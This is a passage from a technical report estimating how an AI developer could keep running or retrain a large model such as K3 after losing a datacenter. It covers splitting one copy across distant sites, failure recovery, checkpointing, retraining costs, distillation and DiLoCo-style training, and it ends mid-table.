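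Thorough testing also requires a lot of output. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that running K3 through the Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, cost $2,437. At $15 per million output tokens, that buys at most 162 million tokens. A single user's stream on a B300 server would take 17 days to produce that many, and the workstation would take over ten months.

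### A surviving cluster and a large campus

Suppose a developer loses a campus with 100,000 B300s but still has a cluster of 1,024 elsewhere, with a copy of K3's weights. The cluster has about 1% as many chips as the campus had.

LMSYS' replay of real coding sessions on eight GB300s is a starting point for estimating how many agents the hardware could run. Long sessions take up a lot of working memory, and each GPU usually keeps a full copy of much of it. LMSYS instead divided this memory among the GPUs, which let them handle 48 sessions at once. They generated 541 tokens per second in total, or about 11 per session.

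| | Surviving cluster (1,024 B300s) | Large campus (100,000 B300s) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at 8 GPUs each | 128 | 12,500 |
| Copies at 64 GPUs each | 16 | 1,562 |
| Coding agents, at 48 per 8 GPUs | 6,144 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per day, at 2,000 per second per GPU | 177 billion | 17.3 trillion |

The last row uses vLLM's figure for serving many customers efficiently, so the cluster couldn't reach that figure while also running 6,144 coding agents. The surviving cluster could handle around 9% of OpenRouter's total 2025 traffic, and the campus could handle almost nine times the total.

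An older cluster could also hold copies of K3. Venado at Los Alamos has 2,560 chips of the H100's generation, enough for 80 copies at 32 chips per copy.

The developer could still give each of 1,000 researchers six coding agents with the same weights and abilities as before. But if the campus had been running near capacity, about 99% of its work would have to stop or move to rented hardware.

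## Can one copy run across many separate sites?

Calling an AI model "distributed" usually means that many sites each hold a whole copy and each request goes to one of them. Companies that serve customers from several regions already work this way. The sites exchange no data while answering requests, and if one goes down, the others keep answering requests with less total capacity.

Several sites can also share a single copy of a model that none of them could run alone. This matters if a large datacenter is gone and the surviving hardware is single accelerators at scattered sites. Split over 16 sites, K3's weights come to about 98 GB per site, which fits on one H200. The model can run this way, but slowly.

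### Three ways to split a model

The simplest way to split a copy across sites is by layers, which engineers call pipeline parallelism. Each site holds a block of consecutive layers, runs the token through them and sends the result to the next site. K3 has 93 layers, so each of 16 sites would hold about six. Each site would send the next one 7,168 numbers per token, according to Kimi, or about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. That is a minimum, because K3 also uses Attention Residuals, which may require sending more. The last site works out the next token and sends it back to the first to start the loop again.

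In tensor parallelism, the sites split every layer. A site with a sixteenth of a layer's weights can calculate only part of each sum, so all the sites have to exchange partial results, normally twice per layer, before any of them can continue. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* that these exchanges are so sensitive to delay that tensor parallelism stays within one server or a tightly connected group.

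The third way is to split the model by experts, with 56 of K3's 896 experts per layer at each of 16 sites. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) describes the steps. The machine handling a token sends it to the machines that hold the selected experts, which run them and return the results for the first machine to add up. If K3 chose its 16 experts per token at random, they would be spread over about 10 sites, and each layer would have to wait for the slowest of those sites.

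*Accelerating Edge Inference for Distributed MoE Models with Latency-Optimized Expert Placement* (2025) argues that the datacenter version of this method is poorly suited to scattered servers because their memory, speed and connections are uneven. It recommends placing experts so that most requests can stay on the local server.

### K3 on 16 sites

Suppose a message takes 40 milliseconds to travel between any two sites. Light covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber per millisecond, so the sites could be up to 8,000 kilometers apart.

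If each site holds a different group of K3's layers, each token makes 15 hops from one site to the next and one hop back to the start. At 40 milliseconds per hop, the 16 hops take 0.64 seconds. If every layer is split across the sites, each token needs two exchanges in each of the 93 layers. At 40 milliseconds per exchange, the 186 exchanges take about 7.4 seconds.

| Way of splitting | Exchanges per token | Delay per token | Time for 600 tokens |
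|---|---|---|---|
| By layers | 16 | 0.64 seconds | 6.4 minutes |
| Within layers | 186 | 7.4 seconds | 74 minutes |
| By experts | 184 | 7.4 seconds | 74 minutes |

More bandwidth would hardly help, because a connection of 100 megabits per second sends 14 KB in about 1 millisecond, and the data then takes 40 milliseconds to arrive. Sending ten times as much data would add only about 10 milliseconds per hop. Processing adds at least 0.03 seconds per token on H200s, and more with real software, so one user could get at most 1.6 tokens per second with the model split by layers.

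Using fewer sites, or sites closer together, helps much more:

| | 1 millisecond apart (one city) | 10 milliseconds apart | 40 milliseconds apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sites, by layers | 0.002 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 4 sites, by layers | 0.004 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| 16 sites, by layers | 0.016 seconds | 0.16 seconds | 0.64 seconds |
| Any number, within layers | 0.19 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 7.4 seconds |

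Sixteen buildings in one city could therefore share a copy with little loss of speed, if they split it by layers.

Long prompts are an exception to the rule about bandwidth, because all their tokens travel together. A 5,400-token prompt sends 77 megabytes across each boundary between sites, which takes 0.6 seconds at 1 gigabit per second and 6 seconds at 100 megabits per second. Over 15 boundaries, the slower connection would delay the first word of the answer by a minute and a half, unless the sites sent the prompt in pieces and worked on several at once.

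### Serving many requests at once

If there is only one user, each site is idle nearly all the time, waiting for the next token to reach it. Serving more users during that wait raises the total output, but nobody gets an answer any sooner.

| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each user | Data on each connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.2 megabits per second |
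| 16 | 25 | 1.6 | 3 megabits per second |
| 100 | 156 | 1.6 | 18 megabits per second |
| 1,000 | 1,560 | 1.6 | 179 megabits per second |

These are upper limits, because the sites also need time to process the tokens and memory for the conversations. With one H200 per site, the 16 sites would together have about 690 GB left after loading the weights. That is slightly less than what is left on a server with eight B300s, which handles about 100 requests at once in SGLang's standard setup. The setup in the last row would therefore need more accelerators at each site.

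Chen and colleagues measured how much the network slows down a model split across separate sites. They split LLaMA-30B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, over three GPUs and ran 32 requests together. Sending data between the GPUs took 18% of the time when they were in one datacenter and 57% when they were spread across Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

The BloomBee system hides part of this delay by splitting requests into smaller groups, so a GPU can process one group while the results for another are being sent. On a simulated connection of 20 megabits per second, this raised total output by about 40%. Adding lossless compression brought the gain to 76%. At 500 megabits per second, neither technique was worth using.

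### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding is especially useful between distant sites, because the small model's correct guesses save whole trips through the network. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, give a simple formula for the gain. If N sites each pass their results to the next, the time to produce k tokens is:

Without guessing: k × (computing time + (N − 1) × delay)

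With k correct guesses: k × computing time + (N − 1) × delay

The k tokens share one trip instead of taking k trips. The formula leaves out the hop back to the first site and the time the small model needs. In vLLM's tests, K3 accepted 4.7 tokens per pass on code. At that rate, counting the hop back, the delay falls from 0.64 to 0.14 seconds per token, so one user could get up to 7.3 tokens per second. K3 accepted 2.6 tokens per pass on creative writing, which would lower the limit to 4 tokens per second.

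Song and colleagues measured speedups of up to 2.6 times, but on models with only 8 billion parameters and over fast datacenter connections. They also relaxed the checks on tokens that seemed unimportant, so the output can differ from what the large model would have produced alone. With the loosest checks in one series of tests, accuracy on a coding benchmark fell from 85% to 80%.

Guessing helps less when many people use the system, because the sites have to send data for every guess, including the wrong ones. A connection of 100 megabits per second can carry about 870 tokens per second for K3 without guessing. If every pass contains eight tokens and K3 accepts an average of 4.7, the same connection yields only about 510 tokens per second. Each user still gets answers faster, as long as the connection isn't full.

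BloomBee discards unpromising guesses after the first site to save bandwidth. Even so, guessing raised total output by only 12.5% on a very fast network and 1% at 500 megabits per second. At 250 megabits per second, guessing cut output from 95 to 75 tokens per second, so BloomBee turns it off on slow connections.

*Speculative Pipeline Decoding* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that keeps all the sites working on a single answer. It feeds a new guessed token into the pipeline at every step, without waiting for the previous one to come out. If every guess were right, K3 on 16 sites would produce a token every 40 milliseconds, or 25 per second.

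A wrong guess slows generation, though, because the correct token then has to go through the whole pipeline. If 95% of guesses were right, the average would be about 14 tokens per second. At 80%, it would be about 6, no better than ordinary speculative decoding on code. Yu and colleagues report larger speedups than a leading conventional method achieves when the pipeline has a moderate number of stages.

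### Petals

The 2022 paper "Petals" showed that volunteers could run a very large model together over the internet. Each volunteer's server holds some consecutive layers. The user's computer holds less than 3% of the weights and chooses a chain of servers to cover the other layers, based on the servers' speeds and delays.

Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, across 14 servers in Europe and North America (*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, 2023). Most of the servers had gaming GPUs, and their connections ranged from 100 to 1,000 megabits per second. Together the servers produced 0.83 tokens per second for one user.

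Borzunov and colleagues also ran Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on three GPUs under simulated network conditions. Cutting the bandwidth from 1,000 to 100 megabits per second did not change the speed on short texts. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 to 100 milliseconds slowed the model from 2.29 to 1.57 tokens per second, adding 0.2 seconds per token. The calculation used for K3 gives the same increase, since three servers and the user's computer make four hops of 50 milliseconds each.

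With 12 servers running BLOOM, however, the same change added 0.95 seconds per token, more than the roughly 0.65 seconds expected from 13 hops. Long chains can evidently be slower than the simple calculation suggests, and K3 on 16 sites might be too.

### Newer systems

Later systems improve on Petals mostly by placing the layers better. In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) run each copy on as few sites as possible, all within one region. They ran Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on seven gaming GPUs in separate datacenters about 10 milliseconds apart. In its most favorable comparison, Parallax completed 0.40 requests per second and an older system completed 0.11.

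BloomBee's most realistic test ran LLaMA-30B on three GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada. It produced 108 tokens per second for 32 requests, or about 3.4 per request. Petals produced 89 tokens per second on the same machines. The data sent for each token was about 13 KB, nearly as much as for K3, because the amount depends on the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, not on the model's parameter count.

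Other projects use machines that people already own. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) splits models across the built-in graphics chips of ordinary Intel PCs. In *Prima.cpp* (2025), Li, Li and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model on a Mac, a laptop, a desktop and a phone sharing a Wi-Fi network. The four devices didn't have enough free memory for the whole model, so each loaded its next few layers from disk while the others were working. Each token took 0.67 seconds, or 0.44 seconds with speculative decoding, compared with about 10 seconds on the desktop alone.

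*Prima.cpp* also reports measurements for splitting within layers on the home network. A single message took 3 to 7 milliseconds, but one exchange between all the devices took about 150 milliseconds. The model needs 160 exchanges per token, or about 24 seconds. The 7.4 seconds calculated for K3 assumes that an exchange takes no longer than a single message, so K3 would probably take much longer.

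| System | Model | Machines | Tokens per second for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 14 servers on two continents | 0.83 |
| Prima.cpp | Llama, 70 billion | 4 devices in one home | 1.5, or 2.3 with speculative decoding |
| BloomBee | LLaMA-30B | 3 GPUs in the US and Canada | 3.4, with 32 requests at once |

BLOOM, the largest of these models, has about a sixteenth as many parameters as K3, but Petals' results suggest that size itself isn't the main obstacle. K3 needs more memory at each site than BLOOM does, while the delay depends on the number of hops between sites.

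### When a site drops out

A copy split across 16 sites is easier to interrupt than a copy on one site, because all 16 have to work at the same time. If each site is available 99% of the time, independently of the others, the copy is available only 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶). Putting each block of layers on two sites raises this to 99.8% but requires 32 sites.

When a site drops out, the working memory for its layers is also lost. In Petals, the user's computer keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each block of layers. If a server disappears, the computer finds another with the same layers and sends it the saved data, which the new server uses to rebuild the lost memory. For K3, the saved data for a conversation of 20,000 tokens would be about 287 megabytes per site, which would take 23 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second.

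Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a small version of BLOOM and simulated failures. When one in every 1,000 transfers failed, Petals produced 7.8 tokens per second on texts of 1,024 tokens, while a system that started over after each failure produced 0.5. At one failure in 100, Petals still produced 2.2 tokens per second, while the other system didn't finish within an hour. Without failures, though, the simpler system was faster, at 15.5 tokens per second to Petals' 10.7.

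If no other server has the missing layers, the remaining servers have to take them over. Petals and Parallax both do this automatically. Parallax needs less than 10 milliseconds to work out a new plan for 256 GPUs, but loading the weights takes much longer. A group running K3 could prepare by storing all 1.56 TB of weights on disk at every site, so that nobody would have to send them over the internet after a failure. Each site would still load only its own share into memory. If one of the 16 sites failed, the other 15 would need to hold 104 GB each, which still fits on an H200.

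### Jobs that can wait

Whether these speeds are good enough depends mostly on how many tokens must be generated one after another. The table compares K3's speed across 16 distant sites with vLLM's measured speed for one user on a single server with eight GB300s.

| Job | 16 sites | 16 sites, with speculative decoding | One server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer (600 tokens) | 6 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 5 seconds |
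| Hard question (20,000 tokens of reasoning) | 3.6 hours | 45 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Kimi's chip design (5.7 million tokens) | 42 days | 9 days | 14 hours |

Someone with an important question can wait overnight for the answer. Conversation would be painfully slow, and long projects by a single agent would be impractical, especially if each attempt depends on the result of the last. In a fast-moving cyberattack or a battle, the answer would usually come too late.

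Large batches of independent work are a much better fit. Chen and colleagues suggest processing collections of documents, writing routine reports and captioning photos. Handling 100 requests at once, the 16 sites could produce up to 13.5 million tokens a day, enough for 6,750 documents of 2,000 tokens each. For this kind of work, it makes little difference if each document takes 20 minutes.

### Gathering the hardware in one place

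The argument for Petals was that sending results between computers over the internet is faster than loading a huge model's weights from one computer's slower memory for every token. Even in the best case, a single GPU loading BLOOM's weights this way would produce only 0.18 tokens per second, less than a quarter of Petals' speed. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same argument for splitting a model across computers.

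Mixture-of-experts models weaken this argument, because a computer has to load only the selected experts for each token, while BLOOM uses all its parameters. A single computer with K3's experts on a solid-state drive takes just under 2 seconds per token, so the 16 distant sites would be only about three times as fast for one user. The sites help more when serving many people, because with 100 requests at once, the single computer would have to read most of the experts on every pass and would produce only about one token per second in total.

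If the accelerators can be moved, gathering them at one site is usually better than running them across many. The user who ran K3 on 16 H200s at one site got 16.8 tokens per second for a single request, about ten times the limit for 16 distant sites without speculative decoding. At that speed, the chip design would take four days instead of 42, so gathering the hardware would be faster even if transport and installation took a month. The accelerators would need fast connections between them but not a large datacenter, since 16 H200s draw about 11 kilowatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

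Splitting a copy makes more sense when the owners can't or won't give up their machines, as with volunteers. The owners also have to trust one another, because every site handles data from other people's conversations. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses a version of this problem by keeping part of the model on a device the user trusts and the rest on an untrusted cloud server.

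Fear of an attack is a weaker reason to split a copy, at least for an organization with more hardware. A developer with eight B300s at each of 16 sites can run a whole copy of K3 at every site. Each copy would answer at full speed, and losing one site would reduce the developer's running capacity by a sixteenth.

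## If every copy were lost, what would retraining take?

If no copy of a model survives, its developer has to train it again. That takes data, code, practice tasks and experienced people as well as chips.

### What can be backed up besides the weights

The training data is the largest item, but it is easy to copy. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, puts the model's pre-training data at 33 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 132 TB, which is 85 times the size of K3's files and would take 29 hours to send over a 10-gigabit link. Unlike a checkpoint, a finished dataset doesn't change, so the developer only has to send it once.

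A developer without a backup could download much of the raw text again, but would have to repeat the processing. For *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI had a language model rewrite good source texts in different styles, so that K2 could learn the same facts from varied wording. An early version of K2 scored 23.8% on a quiz of short factual questions after ten passes over the original text, and 28.9% after one pass over ten rewritten versions. Redoing the rewriting would take computing power and another capable model.

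Code and settings take up very little space. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 375 billion parameters, yet its main pre-training settings fit into two rows of a table. Its developers have also published their training software. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that researchers can pass on the know-how in their heads in a sentence or two.

The practice tasks are for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces the attempts that score well. For K2, Moonshot AI collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real software tools and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones. It also used public code to build programming tasks with tests to check the answers. All of this can be stored as files, but using it takes many ordinary computers alongside the accelerators. K2's system could run more than 10,000 isolated test environments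 at once.

These files may be worth more than any new algorithm. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model's post-training used only established methods, and all the substantive changes were in the data and tasks.

Training runs still depend on people, who can't be backed up. During K2-Horizon's largest run, the model's error jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The software resumed from a checkpoint 55 steps earlier, but the error kept spiking at nearly the same place. The run got past that point only after it was restarted from about 3,500 steps back. Some 1,000 steps later, the software resumed more than forty times from another checkpoint that was too recent to help. The developers had set no limit on these restarts because they wanted an engineer to notice the pattern and decide how far to go back.

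### The arithmetic of a training run

A simple rule gives the computing needed for pre-training:

Training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Two of the six FLOP go to running the model on the token, as in inference. The other four go to working backward from the error. For each parameter, the program does one multiplication and one addition to calculate how the parameter should change, and one more of each to pass the error back to the previous layer.

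DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so its pre-training took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Large runs reach perhaps 40% of that, because the chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At that rate, pre-training would take 10,000 H100s 28 days and cost about $13.5 million at $2 per chip per hour.

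Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in mid-2025. That is about 50 times the compute used to train V4-Pro, and would take 100,000 H100s about 145 days at 40% utilization.

Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Those hours would take only 103 days on 100,000 H100s. This estimate and the earlier one can both be right if the chips averaged about 56% of their peak 16-bit speed, or did some of the work at lower precision. Epoch warns that its figures rest largely on vague public statements by xAI.

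| Cluster, at 40% use | V4-Pro (9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 B300s | 4 months | 17 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 days | 145 days |

The first row is the surviving cluster from the earlier example, assuming that a B300 does 2.25 times as much arithmetic as an H100. A cluster that size could run thousands of coding agents or retrain V4-Pro in a few months, but retraining Grok 4 on it would take far too long. Developers do train large models on small clusters. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, whose developers planned for about 70 days of pre-training on 512 Nvidia B200s.

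The largest training runs probably now use far more computing than Grok 4's did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing used in the largest runs grows about fivefold a year. On that trend, a leading run in mid-2026 would take 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or two years on the same 100,000 H100s.

### Why the second time is cheaper

The rule covers one clean pass through the pre-training data and leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add a lot to the total. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then combined their abilities into one model.

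It also leaves out failed work. K2-Horizon's developers had to return to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one 40 times during their largest pre-training run. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, about 2% of that phase of training.

Experiments are probably the biggest omission. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025. A run as expensive as Grok 4's would be just over 5% of the 2025 figure. The comparison is loose because it mixes two companies and OpenAI was developing several models, but it suggests that final training runs are a small part of research and development computing costs.

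A developer who retrains a lost model can skip most of the experiments, because their results are already in the settings and the code. K2-Horizon's team trained many small models to choose its settings. The team found, among other things, that it should halve its planned batch size (the amount of text processed between adjustments), and that result is now stored as a single number in a file.

The developer can also skip much of the debugging. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recounts the problems in training Solar Open, a Korean model with 102 billion parameters, on 60 servers. A data-loading fault delayed the start by more than eight hours. Expanding from 16 to 60 servers cut the processing speed by 22% until the team retuned the software. Fixing a mismatch between number formats made training 13.7% faster. A second run with the same code would have these fixes from the start,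 but switching to a different chip could bring new problems, since some of Solar Open's early trouble came from software that didn't yet fully support its B200 chips.

The retrained model would usually be similar to the original but not identical. Chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and these small differences grow during training. DeepSeek wrote software for V4 that gives exactly the same result every time. A developer using this kind of software could in principle reproduce the original weights by training on the same data, in the same order, on the same hardware.

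### How much better methods help

Retraining also takes less computing the older the lost model is, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to reach the same ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60 each year.

The low figure, a factor of 2.8 a year, comes from the eight-month halving time in Ho and colleagues (2024) mentioned earlier. It covers only pre-training up to 2023, so it mostly predates reasoning models and leaves out gains from post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 6 a year.

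The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and fits a line through the models that reached a given ability with the least computing. By this estimate, the computing needed to match a level that somebody else has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

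The table shows how long it would take to train a model as capable as Grok 4 on 100,000 H100s if each rate held.

| Yearly reduction in computing | One year after the original | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145 days | 145 days |
| 3 times | 48 days | 16 days |
| 6 times | 24 days | 4 days |
| 16 times | 9 days | 14 hours |
| 60 times | 2.4 days | 1 hour |

The catch-up rate is more relevant to a recovering developer, who is also trying to reach a level that has been reached before. But MIRI's figure is probably too high. Newer models are often tuned to do well on benchmarks, and some have seen the test questions in training. Many also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to inference.

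Other estimates leave the rate uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that reached the same level of ability at different times and found that the training compute needed fell 2-fold to 400-fold a year. The median was about 10-fold, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable. Epoch AI thinks the reduction is severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

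It is also unclear which developers can benefit from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, a switch to a new type of network and a better balance between model size and data. Both help more with more computing power, so a developer left with a small cluster might gain less than the averages suggest. According to Epoch AI, much of the progress may be due to better data, in which case a backup of the latest dataset would also preserve part of it.

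DeepSeek reports that the base model of V4.1-Flash (the model before post-training) matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and does 5–10% better on tests held back from development. V4.1-Flash has 16 billion active parameters and trained on 45 trillion tokens, which is 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule, less than half of V4-Pro's total. But DeepSeek still had V4-Pro while developing V4.1-Flash, and a developer that had lost its best model couldn't use that model to prepare data or check results.

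All these savings grow with the age of the lost model, so an old model would be cheap to replace, but retraining one finished last month would cost almost as much as it did the first time.

The price of computing has also fallen, though by less. In 2024 Erdil assumed $3 an hour for an H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 uses $1.90 to $2.20 an hour for an H100. The lower price cuts the cost of retraining V4-Pro from about $20 million to $13.5 million. Hyperstack still charged $2 an hour in July 2026, so rents may have leveled off, and they would probably rise if a disaster destroyed a large share of the world's chips.

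### Starting from an open model

The quickest way to recover may be to start from somebody else's model. A developer can download an open-weight model, skip pre-training, and apply its own post-training data and tasks. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), for example, describes post-training all the parameters of DeepSeek's V4 models on Huawei's Ascend hardware.

The main drawback of this shortcut is lower quality. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the frontier. DeepSeek put V4-Pro's lag in reasoning at three to six months.

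*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long open models took to match specific closed models on a set of benchmarks. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. In the previous generation, an open model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model.

These lags probably understate what a leading lab would lose. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although K3 may score higher on their benchmarks. The lags also start at a model's release, which may come months after it was finished. After it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI waited 218 days to release it. If a lab lost an unreleased model that was four months old, the best open model could be about eight months behind it.

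### Learning from saved outputs

A developer that has lost the weights may still have a large archive of the model's answers, and can distill a new model from it without the original model (the teacher).

In January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, it also provided some of the best evidence for how well training one model on another's outputs works. It trained an open model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size, on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1.

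| Test | R1 | Smaller model trained on R1's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition math (AIME 2024) | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 71.5 | 62.1 |

The smaller model reached about 90% of R1's scores. The same starting model scored only 47.0 on the math test when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the 800,000 examples would take up 32 GB, far less than R1's weights.

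The result is encouraging for reasoning, but less so for knowledge. Saved answers contain only the facts someone asked about. NVIDIA's Bolt lost a good deal of factual recall even though its teacher was available throughout. Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate the effect of distillation. He says nobody has conclusively shown that R1 was partly distilled from OpenAI's o1, and even if it was, R1 still trailed OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks.

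A teacher model that can still be run is also more useful than an archive of its answers. DeepSeek combined V4's specialist models by having a student model write its own answers while the specialists, acting as teachers, supplied their probabilities for every possible next token. This corrects the student's own mistakes, which saved answers can't do.

A developer could save the teacher's probabilities along with its answers, but backing up the weights would be simpler and take far less storage. Storing a 2-byte probability for each of 130,000 possible tokens would take 260 kilobytes per token of text. For 800,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, that comes to about 2,000 TB, more than 1,000 times the size of K3's files.

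### Losing a run in progress

For a run in progress, the loss depends on the age of the newest off-site checkpoint. Developers save checkpoints often because hardware failures are common. *From Detection to Recovery* cites 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of pre-training for Meta's Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. It also cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes.

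Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. A standard formula gives the best compromise:

Best interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

Solar Open's cluster needed about 18 seconds to save a checkpoint and went 56 hours between failures on average, so the best interval between saves was about 45 minutes. The team actually saved every 2.2 hours for most of the run and lost just under an hour of work per failure on average. Reloading the checkpoint and data took another 33 minutes. With a failure every 30 minutes and the same saving time, the best interval would be about 4 minutes.

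Published intervals between saves vary a good deal. DeepSeek's *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a cluster that typically saves every 5 minutes. *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that with saves every 30 minutes, each failure in the Llama 3 run would have wasted 4,096 GPU-hours on average. K2-Horizon's developers saved about every 250 steps, less than 0.1% of the largest model's pre-training.

Frequent checkpoints don't help if they are destroyed along with the chips. K2-Horizon's developers also copied finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage, but published checkpoint intervals are generally for saves to the cluster's own storage. The table shows what a developer would lose from a Grok 4-sized training run on 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each.

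| Newest surviving checkpoint | Work lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes old | 8,300 chip-hours | $17,000 |
| 2.2 hours old | 220,000 chip-hours | $440,000 |
| 30 hours old | 3 million chip-hours | $6 million |
| None, on day 100 | 240 million chip-hours | $480 million |

The third row matches the worst case worked out earlier for daily off-site transfer, which needs only a 10-gigabit link. The last two rows differ by $474 million, which is a strong reason to pay for the link.

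The off-site copy can be less than a full checkpoint. Partway through pre-training, K2-Horizon's developers changed the data for their largest model and restarted from the weights alone, discarding the optimizer's state. They raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) gradually over the first 1,000 steps, then continued for another 239,000. A developer who had saved only the weights, at full training precision, could probably resume the same way and lose little.

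Old checkpoints can also reduce the retraining needed after a finished model is lost. K2-Horizon's largest model was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then went through a middle stage of about 1.9 trillion tokens, followed by post-training. If the finished weights were lost but a copy from the end of pre-training survived, the developer would have to repeat only the middle stage, which used about 11% of the tokens in the first two stages, and the post-training.

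The developer would still need somewhere to resume the run. Moonshot AI designed K2's training to work on any multiple of 256 GPUs, so it could adapt to the available hardware. A run that started on 10,000 chips could continue on 256 at another site, but at about a fortieth of the speed.

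## Can scattered clusters train a frontier model together?

A developer that loses its main site may be left with only smaller ones, none big enough to finish a training run alone. Several groups have trained models across scattered clusters over ordinary internet connections. The main difficulty is the amount of data the clusters have to exchange.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The usual way to divide training between clusters is data parallelism. Each cluster holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of a batch of text to calculate a gradient, a list of adjustments with one number for every parameter. The clusters average their gradients and all apply the same adjustment, so their copies stay identical. No cluster can begin the next step until it has the average.

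For a model with K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, a gradient at 2 bytes per parameter is 5.6 TB. Sending it takes about 7.5 minutes at 100 gigabits per second. If two clusters of 5,000 H100s each trained such a model in batches of 63 million tokens, the largest DeepSeek used for V3, the chips would need about 10 seconds to process a batch at 40% of their peak speed. They would then wait 7.5 minutes for the exchange, leaving them idle 98% of the time.

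Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training V3 took about 235,000 steps. At 7.5 minutes per exchange, the exchanges alone would take over three years. Epoch AI calculates that training V3 this way over a typical home connection, which uploads 60 megabits per second, would take 5,000 years.

### DiLoCo step by step

The best-known solution is to exchange data much less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced a method for this at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". Each round has five steps:

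1. All clusters start from the same weights.
2. Each cluster trains alone for many steps, such as 100, on its own share of the data.
3. Each cluster subtracts its new weights from the starting weights and sends the difference.
4. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, averages the differences and uses the result to update the starting weights.
5. All clusters load the updated weights and begin the next round.

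Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and two clusters move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The decreases are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, which means it keeps a running record of earlier rounds and moves a parameter further if several rounds in a row have moved it in the same direction. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging did noticeably worse than this method.

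The table shows how much time this saves the two clusters in the example over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. It also shows the effect of rounding the differences to 4 bits per parameter before sending them.

| Exchange | Data sent | Training between exchanges | Time to send | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 10 seconds | 7.5 minutes | 2% |
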